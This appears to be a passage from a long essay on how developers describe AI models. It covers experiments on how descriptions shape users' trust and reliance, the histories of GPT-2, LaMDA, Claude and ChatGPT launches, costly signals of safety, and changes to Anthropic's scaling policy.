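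Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted a change in someone's opinion of their model. The quality of the person's work barely predicted it, with standardized coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence (zero means no relationship). The change was more strongly related to whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and to how much their confidence in working with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36). These are correlations among questionnaires that the same people filled in during one session, and someone who enjoyed the session would probably score highly on all of them.

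The researchers conclude that leaderboards based on users' votes partly measure how well developers have managed expectations. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard they cite, hides the models' names until people vote, which should remove most of this effect unless voters recognize a model by its style. Customer surveys and in-app ratings don't hide the model's name, so expectations can still affect them.

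### When experience corrects a description

Psychologists have two theories about what happens when a product differs from its description. Under assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so praise raises their opinion even after they have used the product. Under contrast theory, people judge the product by how far it differs from what they expected, so praise lowers their opinion.

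Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the competing theories in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants planned a holiday with a travel chatbot that was secretly a human customer-service worker. The researchers told some participants that the bot was modeled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modeled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". The workers didn't know which description each participant had read.

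Before the chat, people who had read a humble description rated the bot's likely usability at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 among those who had read an impressive one. After the chat, they rated the same service higher than the other group did, at 4.02 against 3.58, and were more eager to keep using it, at 4.25 against 3.42. A third group, which read no description, had started with expectations of 2.99, almost as high as those of people who had read about a professional. This fits the small effect of overselling that Morabito and colleagues found.

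The travel experiment's results therefore fit contrast theory, whereas the landing pages had a lasting effect in the direction that assimilation theory predicts. The quality of the product may explain part of the difference. The travel chatbot was played by a competent human, who exceeded everyone's expectations of a 2020 chatbot and most surprised the people expecting a toddler. Many of the people who saw Morabito and colleagues' exaggerated landing pages used a weak model, which disappointed them.

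Few companies would compare their product to a toddler, and less extreme modesty seems to gain little goodwill. In a follow-up, Khadpe and colleagues added the descriptions "middle schooler", "young student" and "recent graduate". Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but the differences among the other four descriptions were too small to be reliable.

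Experience can correct what people are told about an AI only if they can tell how well it works. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two experiments in which 369 and 100 participants solved word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help them, but there was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. Those who believed in the AI expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had. They could not see what the supposed AI had contributed, so they had no evidence against the claim.

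In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants still had high expectations of a sham AI even when the researchers had described it negatively. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) also found that a negative description was less persuasive than a positive one in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. They gave 310 people a chatbot for mental-health support and told each of them that it cared about them, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. People who heard that it cared found it more trustworthy and effective, while fewer than half of those who heard that it was manipulative believed the description.

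People in these studies believed praise more readily than criticism, but on the landing pages a poor description had the larger effect. This may be because the landing pages named real models and gave scores. Low marks for GPT-3.5 next to its successors are a specific criticism, and many people already know that it is an old model. People weigh a vague warning about an unknown system against whatever they already believe about AI. If this explanation is right, a developer that wants customers to be cautious should publish specific weaknesses rather than a general disclaimer.

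### Telling people how often a system fails

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested specific warnings with an email assistant they built to highlight meeting requests. They made it right exactly half the time, while people in a trial run had expected it to be right about 75% of the time.

The researchers tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing 50% accuracy, a set of example sentences with the assistant's verdicts, and a slider that let users choose between more false alarms and more missed requests. In an initial study, people who had seen the gauge still expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for people who had not, so the gauge corrected less than half of the overestimate.

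In the main study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right half the time, but one's errors were mostly false alarms and the other's were mostly missed meeting requests. Users guessed that the version with more false alarms was right about 71% of the time and the other about 58%, probably because ignoring a wrong highlight takes a moment, while a missed request means scheduling the meeting by hand. Customers may therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure about how useful a product will be to them.

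Preparing users raised their acceptance of the version that disappointed them from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale, and made no difference to acceptance of the more popular version. Being honest with users therefore did not reduce acceptance. It also took little time, as users spent an average of only 15 seconds looking at the gauge, examples or slider. But prepared users handled the emails no faster and no more accurately than other users.

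A description of an AI can change people's behavior without mentioning the AI's ability. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw a profile of an AI's supposed values before writing with its help relied on it less. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), calling a language model a companion changed which mental abilities people thought it had, but had mixed effects on how much they relied on its answers. The same paper reviews earlier experiments in which telling people a system's accuracy tended to increase reliance, while having the system express uncertainty reduced it.

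### What trust does to decisions

Ratings matter for safety only if they affect what people do. Researchers measure this behavior as over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both among medical doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each one, they chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated how much they trusted the AI. The AI was right about 71% of the time.

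The researchers looked at cases in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed. Doctors switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected a correct AI diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Both errors can harm a patient, and lowering everyone's trust would reduce the first but increase the second.

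Srinivasan and Thomason didn't vary what the doctors heard about the AI beforehand. The doctors' trust rose and fell from case to case, and those who trust easily may differ from the rest in other ways. The experiment therefore can't show how much a boastful launch would increase over-reliance, but it suggests that a launch would matter most early on, before users have seen the system succeed and fail.

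The researchers also tried giving doctors and other participants reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high, and reasons to believe it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance on the AI by up to 38%. A launch post can't adapt in this way, because it gives overconfident and nervous users the same message.

### A market with bad systems in it

Customers also have to decide which AI system to use, and a bad one may look like a good one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this problem with used cars. Buyers who can't recognize a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less, until in the worst case only lemons are left.

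Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a market of this kind with 330 participants. Each person made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. The researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision so that nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

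There were three markets, in which three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. In each market one group saw only the systems' names, and another also saw an accuracy score from outside tests. This gave six groups of 50 people. The score was honest but incomplete. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, because they did well in tests and badly in use. If *λ* is the share of lemons, the chance that a system with a high score is good is:

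(1 − *λ*) / ((1 − *λ*) + *λ*/3)

With six lemons in ten, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two in three. Such a system would be right ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15% = 65% of the time. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so with the scores, using AI was worthwhile in that market. The table shows the same calculation for each market and how often people actually handed a decision over to AI.

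| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance of a right answer from a random system | Chance from a system with a high score | Decisions people handed to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

A typical participant would have earned the most by always using AI in the market with three lemons and never using it in the market with nine. Participants adjusted their use of AI in the right direction but not nearly enough, using it too little in the first market and too much in the second. Their guesses about the number of lemons hardly improved, even though they learned the result of every decision.

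Seeing the scores did not reliably change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. When three in ten systems were lemons, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than people who saw only names. When six in ten were lemons, they got about 0.8 more. When nine in ten were lemons, the gain was too small to be reliable, because most of the high scores belonged to lemons.

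This result matters to the wider dispute because people often equate publishing an AI's capabilities with stirring up demand for it. In this market, people who saw a partial but honest figure chose better systems but did not use AI more. Real developers choose which figures to publish, though. Erlei and colleagues fixed both prices and sellers' behavior, so they tested whether buyers can use honest information but not whether sellers would provide it.

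The researchers also gave 30 people complete information in the market with nine lemons, so they could see which system was good and knew it would be right 90% of the time. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. By answering the rest themselves, they missed about five correct answers out of 30.

Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible causes. The experiment doesn't show which is right, and there are more ordinary explanations. Each right answer earned about ten pence, so those five answers were worth about 50 pence, which some people might give up to make their own decisions. Seeing nine bad systems on the screen every round may also have made people doubt the tenth. Still, the finding counts against the hope that accurate information alone will produce calibrated trust.

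### Driver assistance

In most of these experiments, people who trusted the AI too much lost only a few pence, whereas drivers who trust their car too much can die. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The institute asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them only the names. When asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, though Tesla told drivers to keep them on. For each of the other names, including "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise", the figure was 33% or less. The survey measured what people believed, not how they drove, and some answers may have reflected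 news reports about Tesla rather than the name itself.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) avoided that problem by inventing names. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, all participants drove the same model of car. Some heard that its system was called "AutonoDrive" and had a briefing that stressed what it could do. Others heard that it was called "DriveAssist" and had a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group more often overestimated the system and was more willing to do risky things while using it, such as holding a phone. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment can't show how much the name alone mattered.

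Drivers also have a harder time learning from experience that a system's abilities were exaggerated. The email assistant failed in half of all cases, and its users soon noticed. A driver-assistance system may work for months before it meets a situation it can't handle, and every uneventful trip seems to confirm what its name implies. Regulators and courts have since challenged how carmakers market these systems.

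### From the laboratory to a launch

It's hard to say how large these effects would be in a real launch. The experiments lasted minutes, usually with paid volunteers, while real customers may use a model every day for a year and so have more chances to notice its faults. However, participants in the lemon market had 30 chances and learned little.

Laboratory participants also pay unusual attention to what they read. Morabito and colleagues let people continue only if they could answer questions about the landing page, whereas many ChatGPT users have never read a launch post. But a real campaign repeats its message through advertisements, coworkers and the news, and participants read no newspaper reports about the model in the laboratory. The experiments might therefore exaggerate or understate the effect of promotion.

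None of these experiments measured whether a false description of an AI damages trust in its developer. A customer who finds that Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model from earlier, can't do a senior engineer's work may stop believing anything its developer publishes, including safety warnings. Or the customer may just wait for the next version. To find out, an experiment would have to follow the same people through several launches.

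### The price of understatement

Understatement hurts a developer most before anyone has tried the product. Khadpe and colleagues asked another 80 people how willing they would be to try a travel bot, without letting them use it. The impressive descriptions scored 2.95 out of 5 and the humble ones 1.5. The humble descriptions, which made users happiest, would therefore have attracted the fewest people.

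The researchers suggested attracting people with an impressive description and then lowering their expectations once they begin, for example by having the bot warn that it is still learning. This is sensible advice for a travel bot, but for a medical or legal tool it comes close to overclaiming in the advertisement and correcting the claim in the small print, after some customers have already paid.

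There is only thin evidence that understating an AI's abilities helps people by making them work more carefully. In the landing-page experiment, users whose page undersold the AI wrote longer messages and copied less, but most of them had the strongest models, and their work was no better than the models alone would explain. The evidence that distrust leads people to reject good help is stronger. It includes doctors rejecting correct diagnoses and well-informed people refusing a system that was right nine times in ten.

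Whether it is worse to overstate or understate an AI's ability depends on how easily people notice its failures. Suppose a bank has 200 bugs like those in Heron's test, 120 in small programs and 80 in large ones. If the developer says that Heron merely catches typing errors, the bank's programmers will repair all 200 by hand, including 120 that Heron could have fixed. If the developer calls Heron a senior engineer, the bank may give it all 200, and 80 repairs will fail, 65 of them in large programs. The overstatement wastes only a little time if failed repairs set off an alarm at once, far less than the understatement does. But if failures go unnoticed until customers' payments disappear, the overstatement does much more harm.

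## Delayed and quiet launches, from GPT-2 to Claude

The experiments on trust left out rival developers and the press, which both react to real launches. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a language model or played one down, for different reasons and with very different results.

| Episode | What the developer said | What it withheld | What the press and rivals did |
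|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | A long post with record scores, sample texts and warnings about misuse | The full model, for nine months | Newspapers covered the danger, and five groups rebuilt the model |
| LaMDA (Google, 2021–22) | A public announcement, then calls for caution | General access | An engineer's claim that it was sentient made headlines |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Almost nothing until 2023 | The model and the news that it existed | The press had nothing to report, but OpenAI reportedly heard rumors |
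| ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | A modest "research preview" | A stronger model, GPT-4 | It drew enormous coverage, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot |

### GPT-2: a loud announcement of a withheld model

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it did not intend to release. The model could continue almost any text a person gave it, often for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists record scores on several language tests. On a test of working out what pronouns refer to, GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for humans. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had chosen the sample texts by hand, that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good one, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

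OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce spam, abuse and misleading news. It first published only a version 8% of the full size, MIT Technology Review reported. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and the complete model in November. OpenAI expected others to reproduce its work, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do.

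Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, although the company had called withholding the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Some researchers compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made fakery easy long before. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. A shorter announcement without the warnings would probably have attracted fewer reporters, but OpenAI wanted a debate about publishing such models, which would have been hard to start without publicity.

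That August, OpenAI reported on the first six months. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, the company had found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model. The absence of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare or the model may never have been very dangerous. The five copies are more informative, because they show that the delay could keep GPT-2 from people without much money or skill but could keep it from a capable rival for only a few months.

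*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also warns that a developer that withholds a model decides who may test it, and that testers may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. The paper recommends that a neutral board choose the early testers instead.

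Staged release also fails if someone leaks the model. When Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the full model leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that research into a system's effects on society usually takes weeks, months or even years.

Holding back GPT-2 didn't slow OpenAI's own research. The announcement ended by inviting people excited about "cutting-edge language models" to apply for jobs, and OpenAI introduced the much larger GPT-3 the next year.

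### LaMDA: caution to protect a brand

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in a few narrow demonstrations. In June 2022 one of its engineers said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. The claim was wrong but made headlines, as the newsletter The Peak recalled that December. Few people outside Google could talk to LaMDA, so most readers had no way to judge the engineer's account.

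After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a Google employee asked at a company meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. The worry was that a chatbot's answers can sound legitimate and still be badly wrong, as The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* explains.

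Google was protecting its brand and didn't claim to be preventing a race. It had a profitable search engine that people trusted, and a chatbot that invented facts could damage that trust. A company with this motive will wait only while waiting looks safer than releasing. Dean had told employees that Google was "absolutely looking" to put such models into products, so some release was coming anyway. Still, Google went from asking its staff for patience to hurrying within weeks of a rival's success. In February 2023, about two months after the meeting, MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* reported that Google was fast-tracking its chatbot.

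### Claude: a model the public didn't know about

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and told the public almost nothing about it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which the company published in March 2023, says that Anthropic tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced abilities, even when it didn't publish the details, so it had used Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. The company said it had begun to release the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

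Amodei gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in 2026. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release Claude once another company had started the race, but that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He added that the delay was very expensive and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

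Amodei's recollection deserves some caution, because by 2026 he had investors to impress and critics to answer. The "few months" is his own estimate. But he didn't invent the motive afterwards, since *Core Views* had already warned that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Some people doubted that the delay had prevented anything. In a 2023 online discussion of *Core Views*, one participant guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

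A June 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, later supported part of the guess. It cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately ordered staff to produce a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. It had earlier considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

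These sources are anonymous, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. The sources describe only a rumor that a competitor was building a chatbot. Reuters doesn't report that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude, so that part of the 2023 guess remains unconfirmed.

If the Reuters account is correct, the rumor may have brought ChatGPT's launch forward by about three and a half months. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022. Waiting would then have delayed the start of the chatbot race by three months, until the end of November. If nobody had heard about Claude and OpenAI had launched in mid-March 2023, the delay would have been six and a half months. The rumor would therefore have removed more than half of the delay that Anthropic's restraint could have achieved.

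Another participant in the 2023 discussion ranked a lab's choices by how much each speeds up AI. From least to most, they were building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors learn about, showing one off in demonstrations, and both promoting a system and releasing it to customers. Anthropic seems to have aimed for complete secrecy and ended up with a system that a competitor learned about.

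### ChatGPT: a modest launch and a huge response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with "zero fanfare", according to Will Douglas Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, told him the company hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". The underlying technology was two years old, and OpenAI hoped public feedback would help it fix some of ChatGPT's flaws.

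OpenAI was modest about ChatGPT but still in a hurry to release it. Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and to see how people would use the chatbot, even though some staff worried it wasn't ready, according to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Calling a product a research preview can also help a company launch early, because people forgive more mistakes in an experiment than in a finished product.

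OpenAI employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review reported that, by some estimates, it had 100 million in January. OpenAI made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, which began building the technology into Office and Bing.

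OpenAI had made little effort to promote ChatGPT, but anyone could try it for free, and millions of users publicized it by showing the results to friends. Karnofsky's concern about flashy demonstrations applies here, although the demonstration was the product itself.

ChatGPT's quiet launch also reduced scrutiny inside the company. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't realize it had happened. Helen Toner, who sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, later said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A big launch usually involves more departments, so more people have a chance to object before release.

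### What four cases can show

ChatGPT shows that a product can attract wide attention after a modest announcement, and GPT-2 and LaMDA show that a company can withhold a model and still see it in the headlines. The four cases also make it doubtful that restraint in promotion does much to slow a race once everyone can use the product.

These cases can't show how large any of the effects was, because they differed in more than promotion. GPT-2 continued passages of text, while ChatGPT answered questions, worked much better and cost nothing to use. A more heavily promoted launch might have brought ChatGPT even more users, or the same users a week sooner.

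People also remember these four cases because so much followed from them. Many companies have launched AI products modestly and attracted no attention, and others may have held back models without telling anyone. A history of famous launches leaves these companies out, so it probably exaggerates how often restraint fails.

A company's plans from before it learned of a rival's product are the best evidence of what it would have done otherwise. OpenAI reportedly planned a March 2023 launch until it heard about Anthropic's chatbot. Google was asking its staff for patience until it saw how successful ChatGPT was. Both changes suggest that developers respond to the existence and success of a rival's product, however modestly the rival describes it. The evidence is stronger for Google, because the press reported its executives' remarks at the time, while the account of OpenAI's plan comes from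 anonymous recollections more than three years later.

### Delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Toner and two colleagues, argues that Anthropic's delay might have been useful as evidence that the company took safety seriously, even if the delay gained little time. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the paper.

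The CSET paper is about costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to keep its word. It distinguishes four ways a sender can incur this harm. Costly signals reveal the sender's intentions because someone with different intentions would lose too much by sending them. By contrast, a company can claim to care about safety whatever its intentions, because the claim alone risks nothing.

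| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later, as it carries out the commitment | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of earning the money back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

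The paper classed the Claude delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic accepted that it might lose future revenue. The paper described OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 as a less successful signal of commitment to safety. Researchers valued the card, but the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

A delay can reveal how careful a company is only if a careless company loses more by delaying than a careful one does. This is plausible if a careful company has a use for an unreleased model, such as safety research, while a careless one wants only to sell it. Suppose a careful company loses 2 units by delaying and a careless one loses 5, and the public rewards any company that delays with extra trust. Each company delays if the reward is greater than its loss.

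| Reward in public trust | Careful firm (cost 2) | Careless firm (cost 5) | What outsiders learn from a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would lose 1, so it releases | Would lose 4, so it releases | There is no delay to learn from |
| 3 | Gains 1, so it delays | Would lose 2, so it releases | The firm is careful |
| 6 | Gains 4, so it delays | Gains 1, so it delays | Nothing |

A delay therefore identifies the careful firm only when the reward is between 2 and 5. If people praise delay too generously, careless firms will delay too, and customers will no longer be able to tell the firms apart.

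The public might notice this and reward delay less. Suppose half of all firms are careful, and people give a firm a reward of 6 only if they are certain it is careful, but 3 if they think the chance is one in two. When all firms delay, the reward for delaying falls to 3, so careless firms stop. Once only careful firms delay, the reward rises to 6 and careless firms have a reason to delay again.

The two effects balance when one careless firm in five delays. Among 100 firms, 50 careful and 10 careless ones then delay, so a firm that delays has a 50 in 60 chance of being careful. The reward is 6 × 50/60 = 5, which equals what a careless firm loses by delaying, so careless firms have no reason to change what they do. Delay is then good evidence of care, but not proof. If the reward for a firm known to be careful rose from 6 to 10 or more, every careless firm would delay, and delay would again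 be no evidence of care.

How much a real company loses by delaying a launch also depends on things unrelated to how careful it is. Google had less to lose by holding back LaMDA because it already made large profits from search and had a reputation to protect. Its delay is therefore little evidence of how much it cared about safety.

The Claude delay is better evidence, but weaker than it looks in hindsight. Amodei says it was very expensive, and it probably was. But in 2022 even OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how many people would want a chatbot, so Anthropic is unlikely to have known what it was giving up. An unexpected loss reveals much less about a company's priorities than one it knowingly accepts. Anthropic also didn't announce the delay at the time, so the delay couldn't reassure rivals, and the rumor that reached OpenAI was about a competing product.

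A public delay might have had more effect. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that even a well-meaning company may be unable to afford better practices on its own, since it would pay for them while rivals took its customers. A believable signal from one company can make it easier for others to follow. The paper also suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to firm assurances of good conduct. By that standard, a private decision to wait would be a weak signal, because the company could reverse it at any time.

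### The dispute between Toner and Altman

*Decoding Intentions* might have had few readers if Toner had not been on OpenAI's board. The paper praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur." Altman reprimanded Toner in an email, which The New York Times saw and Futurism described. He said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach.

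Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board, according to a New Yorker account summarized in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. He spoke to directors one at a time, and when they compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and considered the discussions a normal boardroom debate.

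The board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days after employees threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. Hetzner reports that she later accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out. She also said the board was already seriously discussing firing him because he had withheld information for years. The paper was therefore at most one of several causes.

Both sides had a reasonable complaint. Many companies would object if a director publicly praised a competitor during a federal investigation. But Toner was writing for policymakers as a CSET researcher, and a director who can't compare her company's conduct with a rival's is poorly placed to oversee the company. She told the board that she regretted some of the wording and had not expected a wide audience.

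### What became of Anthropic's restraint

Some people who spoke to Anthropic in its early days believed it had promised more than a single delay. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression that the company had committed not to advance the frontier, meaning the level of the best available models. The writer known as Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build very strong models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to raise the public standard.

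Some others at Anthropic recalled this as a rough priority at the time, never an explicit commitment. One who joined in 2023 wrote that colleagues had talked about timing releases carefully, but only as general thoughts about strategy.

The first two versions of Claude fit either account, since neither was as capable overall as OpenAI's best model. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common tests. Whether this broke a promise depends on what was said in private conversations, and nobody has produced the promise in writing. Amodei may have spoken loosely, his listeners may have heard what they hoped to hear, or the company may have changed its mind. In any case, an unwritten promise is a poor signal, because a company faces few consequences for dropping a commitment that nobody can prove it made.

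In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Publishing the promise tied Anthropic's hands, since anyone could read it and criticize the company for breaking it.

Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) quotes the new policy, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would also publish safety goals and grade itself against them. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* overstates the change when it argues that the company had removed its only real brake. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, although it decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

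Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when AI was advancing so quickly, according to Frontier Voices. A good argument for this view is that if a company without a lead pauses, the public faces the same danger from its rivals' models a few weeks later. But a company with a large lead loses little by waiting, so outsiders learn less about its priorities when it does. Anthropic gave up the part of the promise that would have required the most sacrifice, and would therefore have shown outsiders the most about its priorities.

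Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her view, its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already cause. Other events that year make it harder to dismiss all of Anthropic's restraint as marketing. Around the time it changed the policy, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. In April, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, as *The Deferral Trap* describes.

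Another critic argued in a long online forum post that Anthropic's leaders had gone back on their assurances about not pushing the frontier. The critic also accused the company of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy without openly admitting it, for example by removing a commitment to plan for pauses, and urged Anthropic's staff to demand answers.

Anthropic had defended working at the frontier in *Core Views*, arguing that some dangers might appear only in the most advanced models and that a company has to build such models to study them. That argument can justify training a powerful model, but it doesn't explain why the company must also sell it. To justify selling it, Anthropic has to add that it could not pay for the next model without customers.

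## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Critics called the announcement advertising, applying an older argument that talk of AI's dangers helps sell AI.

### The argument that fear sells

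Clea Bourne, who studies promotion at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (2024) that the technology industry switched from excitement to "doomsday hype" in 2023, after investment in AI start-ups had fallen steeply. Bourne points to two open letters that spring, one asking labs to pause their largest experiments and the other ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the weeks after the letters, the companies in the NASDAQ 100, a technology-heavy share index, gained more than $4 trillion in value. Bourne quotes an analyst's explanation that investors who expect AI to take over can protect themselves only "by owning the damn robots".

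The timing doesn't show that the letters caused the rally. ChatGPT had just become hugely popular, and in May the chipmaker Nvidia forecast far higher sales than analysts had expected. Bourne writes that the S&P 500 index rose 159% in those weeks, which can't be right, since it gained about 24% in all of 2023. Bourne also attributes both letters to the technology industry, but nonprofits organized them.

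Critics of AI can spread a company's message too. Lee Vinsel, who coined the word "criti-hype", discussed the idea in an interview for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. According to a summary of his reasoning published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, critical researchers often choose their topics by looking at new technologies, without asking how common those technologies or their harms are. A columnist who warns that Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, could empty every bank account in the country attacks its developer but also tells readers that Heron is astonishingly capable.

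Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a frightening anecdote in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The essay suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gives a psychological reason why such stories may work as advertising. Studies going back to the 1940s found that an argument is more persuasive if it admits its own weaknesses, especially to educated or skeptical audiences.

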